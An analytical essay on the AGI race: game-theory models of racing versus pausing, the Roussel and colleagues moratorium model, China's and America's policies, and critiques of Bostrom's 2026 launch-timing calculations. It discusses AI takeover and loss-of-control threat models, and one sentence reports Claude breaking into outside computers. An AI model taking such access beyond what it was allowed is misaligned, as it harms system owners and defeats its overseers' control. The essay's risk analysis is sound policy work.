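Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from that description and changes the payoffs in three steps. Each number in the table is the value of an outcome to one state, and only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

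| Outcome for you | As supporters of racing see it | After adding the risks | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only you race | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only your rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They first reduce the value they assign to a race between both sides, because they see several ways it could end in catastrophe. An AI could take over, its owner could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, repeated disruption could bring down society, or people could gradually hand over power. Solving alignment would directly remove only the danger of an AI takeover.

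Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test showing that a model is dangerous helps only if the developer can stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Laws and treaties also take time, and faster computers do little to speed them up.

The second change lowers the value of racing alone. To dominate a rival, a country may need to be many levels of AI ahead, rather than one level as supporters assume. Such a lead is hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five stops the most capable states. An intelligence explosion might create a bigger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would dominate.

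There is still a case for racing after these two changes. In the third column, racing and holding back are equally good if your rival holds back, and racing is better if your rival races. The final change, cooperation, raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, so holding back becomes the best reply to a rival who holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase hares alone. Taken literally, the final numbers make holding back the better choice whenever you think there is more than a one in three chance that your rival will hold back.

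The case against racing therefore depends on whether the two countries could check that an agreement was being kept. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is possible, because frontier AI still needs large data centres that inspectors can find. They admit that with better algorithms, smaller sites may eventually be enough.

They also argue that a country can create the rival it fears. If the United States announces a race, Chinese leaders have more reason to join one. This effect can make holding back the better choice, even with the payoffs that supporters of racing would choose. Suppose China would hold back 80 per cent of the time if the United States did, but only 10 per cent of the time if the United States raced. Holding back is then worth 2.4 to the United States (0.8 × 3), and racing is worth 2.2 (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2). The usual argument for cheating in a prisoner's dilemma assumes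 that one side's choice has no effect on the other's.

### How the best choice changes with the danger

A simple example shows how large the risk has to be before a state should stop, which the table above does not show. Two equal states each choose to race or hold back. Winning with the AI under control is worth 100 to a state, seeing the rival do so is worth 0, and losing control of the AI is worth −100 to each. If neither races, they share the benefits of slower progress, worth 50 to each.

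A state that races alone always wins. If two states race, each has an even chance of winning, but the closer contest raises the winner's risk of losing control by half, for example from 10 per cent to 15 per cent.

| Your result | 10% risk with one racer | 30% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only you race | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Only your rival races | −10 | −30 | −50 |
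| Both race | 27.5 | −17.5 | −62.5 |
| Best reply if your rival holds back | Race | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best reply if your rival races | Race | Race | Hold back |

The example is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is below 25 per cent. Between 25 and 40 per cent, each state should hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 40 per cent, it should hold back even if the other races, because joining in would mainly add to the danger. If losing control is scored at −1,000, ten times as bad, the two thresholds fall to about 4.5 and 8.7 per cent.

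This analysis assumes that a second racer makes the winner more dangerous. If it didn't, the best reply to a racing rival would be to race too, at any risk short of certainty, because the rival would impose the same danger anyway. The outcome also depends on each side's estimate of the risk. If American leaders put it at 10 per cent and Chinese leaders put it at 30, the Americans will race whatever China does, and China's best reply will be to race too.

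### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a fuller model of two states that choose between racing and a moratorium. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. The model has four main variables:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in ability, with 0 meaning that the states are equal.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
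- C is the cost of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. The larger it is, the more luck decides who wins.

A state that pauses is completely safe. A state that races has a safety level, s, of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both states. Racing also gives it a head start of B = (1 − s) / σ over a state that pauses.

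Let q be the chance that the other state would win if both made the same choice. Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and the better reply to a rival that races when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

These formulas give the following thresholds:

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
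| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| The same, but W = 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| The same as the first, but σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| The leader, when Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Always | C above 1.4 |
| The state behind, in the same race | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds". For equal states in the first row, the lowest costs produce Preemption, in which both race. Costs between 1.6 and 8.9 produce Trust, in which each will pause if it expects the other to. Costs above 8.9 produce Safe Harmony, in which both pause without needing any assurance. The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. In the last two rows, if C is 2, the leader pauses but the other state keeps racing, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

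This partly answers the claim that a pause would give China the lead. In that example, the leader's pause is a real sacrifice, since it raises the rival's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader still does better by pausing, because a safe victory remains more likely than not and the leader cares enough about avoiding a catastrophe. The state behind is harder to persuade, so an agreement would have to offer it something, such as a share of the benefits, which lowers W in the model.

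The result depends on what leaders fear. If an official thinks losing to a rival is as bad as losing control of the AI, C is 0 when W is 1, and the official will race against an equally matched rival. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to show how officials might come to accept such a gamble.

The model's moratorium is also milder than a real one, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence with perfect safety. A ban that nobody knew when to lift would give neither state that reward. The model ends with the first superintelligence and leaves out the difficulty of checking that the other side has paused. It shows that self-interest can favour stopping, but not that it currently does.

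Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders now see the danger as greater than they once did. They cite warnings from scientists since 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of that evidence predates President Trump's return to office in 2025, and setting up an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a race.

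### Is China racing?

In October 2026 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing with Matthew Rendall, argued in the triple-risk paper that an American race to build superintelligence could lead to defeat, war or loss of control. They argued that war could start by mistake, because nobody can count AI as they count missiles, and both sides might expect to win. They also warned that a race would raise tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

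*The Case For and Against Building Superintelligence as Fast as Possible by Any Method* says that China is not visibly racing to superintelligence. It cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race came almost entirely from American companies and commentators. The US government has not consistently acted as though it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

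China's official documents support part of this view. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set the competitive goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, with a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030, and neither plan makes superintelligence its target.

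In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's foreign ministry said AI should always remain under human control. It also opposed using technological monopolies to hold other countries back, an evident reference to American limits on chip exports. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China therefore publicly holds that AI needs common rules and that China must be free to catch up. Governments do not announce secret projects, so these statements are weak evidence that China has none, but American negotiators can test whether China will stand by them.

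China would also find it hard to win soon. Aschenbrenner had expected electricity to limit the largest AI projects more than chips would, and thought China could produce enough of both. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 6 November 2026, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China had plenty of energy, but Huawei made far fewer chips than Nvidia.

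This compares two sites, not two countries. A smaller computer is also enough to run a stolen model or learn from a rival's published one. In 2025 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney thought the two countries' AI systems were only months apart, despite the American advantage in chips. Still, China's chip shortage weakens the claim that any American delay would let China win. It suggests that the United States has some time to work on safety, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted a lead.

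Countries can also cooperate without slowing down. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. The triple-risk paper compares this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But better alignment can make an AI more useful to an army, whereas a better lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

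### Public opinion and American policy

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement rejected all three claims in the case for building superintelligence quickly, since it called for delay, public consent and a method scientists trust.

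In the institute's own polling, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this, but that poll, from May 2023, was on a different question: 61 per cent thought AI threatened humanity's future. The institute's newer poll is good evidence that Americans want safety first, but someone could give that answer and still oppose an American pause if China carried on.

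President Trump's position shifted during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

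Trump now accepts that AI carries risks, but he still judges safeguards by their effect on the race with China. He could therefore support an agreement that slows both countries, but is much less likely to support limits on the United States alone.

Congress was considering such limits by December. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

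| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

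The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the race, because the MONITOR Act requires approval only before release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally before then. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which makes a strong law more likely, but Trump could veto it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that time.

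## Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people now alive, and its critics

The companies and governments racing to build superintelligence mostly justify speed by pointing to a rival. Nick Bostrom's latest argument would apply even if only one group in the world could build it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asked which launch date would be best for people now alive, judged by how long and how well they could expect to live. He took the person-affecting view, although some of his earlier papers, such as *Astronomical Waste*, had concentrated on future people.

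Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. A healthy person who plays roulette risks a long life for nothing, but a patient with severe heart disease will soon die without the operation. Bostrom thinks humanity is in the patient's position, because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades.

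The comparison to surgery explains why doing nothing is not safe, but it is misleading about who bears the risk. A failed operation kills one patient, who has normally consented, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who had objected.

### Why a 97 per cent risk can raise life expectancy

Bostrom began with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it.

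1. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide, and the median age is a little over 30. People now alive therefore have roughly 40 years left on average.
2. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. If medicine kept everyone's risk at that level, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.
3. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after choosing it is (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
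4. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The limit depends heavily on how much people would gain. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest risk worth taking would be 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67 per cent.

### When to stop waiting

A patient can also postpone surgery until the surgeon has improved. In Bostrom's first model of timing, people have a constant yearly chance of dying, m₀, which is 1/40 before the launch. After a successful launch it falls to m₁, which is 1/1,400. Meanwhile safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate, r. His formula for the best date means that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

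(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the answer is 18.6 per cent. At that point, the gain in safety from another year of waiting no longer outweighs the deaths during that year.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Launch once the risk is down to |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

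If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait is eight months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50 per cent. A long wait is unnecessary when research is very fast and pointless when it is very slow, so the longest waits come when the risk starts very high and research is slow but still useful. A reader pointed out an error in one of these entries in Bostrom's table, which gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year. The formula gives 31.4 years.

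The model overstates how many people would die during a wait. A constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives people 40 more years on average, but it also means that 22 per cent of them die within ten years. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to less than 1 per cent of the population a year, because most people die late in life. If 1 per cent died each year, the best wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent would be 8.6 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be 8 per cent instead of 18.6. Bostrom kept the 2.5 per cent rate in most of his later models, so their waits are probably too short as well.

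### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then added three refinements. The first was discounting, which means giving less weight to years further away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of expected life count as about 33, and 40 years count as about 18. The 1,400 years are then worth less than twice the 40 that people already have, so people should wait longer.

Next he supposed that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which makes an early launch more attractive. But however good the new life was, people facing a 50 per cent risk would still do better to wait while research cut that risk by a tenth each year, because a better life after the launch also makes it more important to survive it.

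Finally, Bostrom took into account that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In the main version of his calculation, based on research in health economics, people refuse that bet at even odds but accept it if the chance of winning is above 60 per cent.

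The delays below come from Bostrom's tables, for the case where research removes a tenth of the risk each year. The limits for a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it follow from his formulas.

| What the model includes | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
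| Discounting as well | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| A life twice as good as well | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years as well | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The 97 per cent figure therefore no longer holds with a modest discount rate. But even with all three refinements, the model's best launch date can still carry a high risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that date is 8.4 years away, when the risk has fallen to 20.6 per cent.

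### Fast to the capability, then a pause

In the models so far, safety research advances steadily. But Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have a real AGI that they can test and use in their work, and to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is ready but not yet in full use. Research reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the next five years and 2 per cent after that. A risk of 20 per cent falls to about 10.5 per cent in the first 1.3 years, but only to 8.1 per cent over the next five years. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent.

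Now suppose that AGI would normally take another five years, and that research would remove 5 per cent of the risk in each of them. If the starting risk was 20 or 50 per cent and people could have AGI immediately, they should take it and pause for 1.3 years. At 80 per cent, they should not speed up at all. Bostrom sums up the general strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also considered tests that give only a rough idea of the danger. A system with a 20 per cent risk would pass four tests out of five, so one pass is only weak evidence that a system is safe. Even so, people who can test do better if they decide when to launch as results come in, rather than fixing a date beforehand. In the scenario above, if they have no idea at first how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per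 cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause and slightly raises the risk, because people no longer wait as long to launch systems that keep passing.

The strategy depends on the burst of progress after AGI arrives, and nobody has measured how large it would be. In the models, catastrophe can happen only at launch, but real systems can do harm earlier, as when Claude broke into outside computers. Bostrom also thought the leading developer was only a few months ahead, so it would need an agreement with its rivals to pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead.

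### Who would gain from haste

The best launch date differs from person to person. If research removes a tenth of the launch risk each year, Bostrom's first formula implies that someone with a 6 per cent yearly chance of dying, roughly that of an 80-year-old, should want a launch once the risk is down to 36 per cent. Someone with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of dying should want to wait until the risk is below 0.3 per cent.

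Bostrom argued that giving priority to the worst off would bring the date forward, though he did not calculate by how much. His reasons were that the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds, and that people with miserable lives have less to lose. He also considered the view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years, which would favour a later date. He replied that old people often lack health and company, and a successful superintelligence could restore both. He cited Tsevat and colleagues, who found in 1998 that more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

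This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives for more time. Bostrom answered that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so concern for relatives might roughly cancel out. But the two groups have different amounts to lose. A child could lose 70 years if an early launch fails, whereas a grandparent may lose ten years of ordinary life and the chance of a much longer one if the launch is delayed.

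An earlier paper, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), also found a gap between private and shared interests. In its model, humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but selfish people who wanted to survive should accept more. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer, since a selfish builder could respond by launching sooner.

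### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom listed fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. Research might move to less careful countries or, if the rules exempted national security, into the armed forces. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the rules, or let a temporary pause become permanent.

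He most favoured a leading company pausing to work on safety while it was ahead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more of the dangers on his list. A strict worldwide ban would stop research from moving elsewhere, but it would also be the most likely to become permanent. As a middle option, he saw room for a limited deal in which the United States and China would stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

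A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that much of this list describes pauses that fail, which is not an argument against a pause that works. But a government choosing a policy cannot know in advance that its pause will work, so it has to consider how the pause might fail. It should also consider how moving quickly might fail, and Bostrom gave no similar list of ways that an attempt to reach AGI quickly and then stop could go wrong.

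### Would the same sums approve killing 97 per cent of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom allowed that the risk in his model could also represent the share of humanity a launch would be expected to kill. This implies, as one reader pointed out, that if a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is worth taking, so is a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and lets the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to Bostrom's gamble, because the survivors could have children.

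Bostrom replied that he had meant his first model to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He had added further models because the first left so much out. He also said that killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance.

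The reader answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes 5 per cent of it each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's first timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32 per cent. The matching plan would kill about a third of humanity. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing may help justify a government's decision not to ban AI, but it does little to justify a company switching on a machine it thinks has a one in three chance of killing everyone.

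### The wish that humanity should continue

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Bostrom's reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on any slim hope of immortality. By that reasoning, people with 20 years left to live should accept any gamble with more than a 1.4 per cent chance of giving them 1,400 years. If one of those generations had taken such a gamble and lost, nobody would be alive today.

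Bostrom answered that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He saw it as one party in a "moral parliament", which gives weight to several moral views, and thought its implications were worth working out. He added that governments spend far more on people now alive than on future generations. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

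The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection that does not require giving weight to people who don't yet exist. Many living people want the world to go on after they die, and Bostrom's models count only the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom thought this wish belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk. But it is a wish of people now alive, so a calculation of what is best for them is incomplete without it.

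Even a little concern for later generations delays the launch considerably. Another reader reran the first timing model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and research removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from 18.6 to about 6 per cent. Every other launch in that table was delayed by at least four years.

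In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accused Bostrom of encouraging haste while leaving himself room to say, when challenged, that he had only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström was also appalled that some of the cases favour an immediate launch at a risk of 95 per cent. The model that counts only years of life does favour this if safety research achieves nothing, but adding a discount rate of 3 per cent to the same case makes never launching the best choice. Häggström's broader complaint is harder to answer, because Bostrom wrote that high risks are "often worth accepting" but left the interests of future people for a later paper.

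### A prize that Bostrom assumed

Bostrom said in the forum discussion that he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily. He pointed out that his fuller models would not always favour an immediate launch even if people could live for a billion years. This is because, at a 3 per cent discount rate, a billion years count for hardly more than 1,400.

One commenter raised a more important objection, that only billionaires might get the extra years. If a tenth of people had 1,400 years left and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years. Building superintelligence would then raise average life expectancy even with a risk of up to 77 per cent that it killed everyone, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain. The limit is also 77 per cent if everyone shares the benefit but there is only a one in ten chance that a safe superintelligence can stop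 ageing.

Other commenters objected that death is not the worst possible result, since whoever controlled a superintelligence might enslave everyone else. In Bostrom's models, a failed launch ends people's lives. If failure instead meant a life as long as the one success would bring, and as bad as that life would be good, the limit would fall from 97 per cent to 49 per cent. Bostrom noted that failure could also be less bad than his models assume, since a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive.

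### Saving the same people another way

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban, reject the claim that delay would lead to more deaths, arguing that a superintelligence built in haste would kill the people it was supposed to save. They can accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still hold this view, because they regard disaster as almost certain and his calculation rules out an immediate launch if the risk of disaster is above 97 per cent. Their reply is much weaker if the risk is 50 per cent, since an early launch would then have an even chance of saving people who would die during a delay.

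They also argue that the sick and dying have better options. Researchers can develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, and AI designed only for medicine can help them. People could also have their brains preserved after death, in the hope that future doctors will revive them.

Bostrom agreed that better medicine would justify a longer wait, and included the possibility in his models. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay might cause no more deaths than a delay of under ten years would now. But he thought progress against ageing had been slow, and he did not estimate how likely a breakthrough was. Even without a breakthrough, better medicine could have a large effect. In his first timing model, with a starting risk of 20 per cent and research removing a tenth each year, halving a death rate of 1 per cent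 would lengthen the best wait from 8.6 to 15.6 years.

Brain preservation is more speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain, but nobody has revived a person this way. Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve enough of the brain for revival, and noted that hardly anyone uses them. Even a chance of revival would make waiting less harmful to people who chose preservation.

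### Permission and method

Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure. Häggström likewise complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. Bostrom told Kulveit that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as an adviser can explain the risks of surgery and leave the decision to the patient.

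That defence is fair, but it means the calculation gives no company or government the right to launch. In the models, one decision-maker picks a date for everyone and either knows the risk or learns about it from tests. A real builder may underestimate the risk. If the true risk is 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait in the first timing model is 9.4 years. A builder who used the same formula but believed the risk was 10 per cent would launch immediately. Bostrom wrote that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

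In these models, the method of building superintelligence matters only through its risk and how quickly research can reduce that risk. Suppose one method is ready now with a 40 per cent risk, and another will be ready in five years with a 10 per cent risk. In Bostrom's first timing model, people can expect 840 more years with the quick method and 1,117 with the slow one, so they should wait. If the quick method's risk were only 15 per cent, they could expect 1,190 years with it and should use it. But that result depends on his high death rate. If 1 per cent of people died each year before the launch, they could expect 1,203 years with the slow method, and waiting would again be better.
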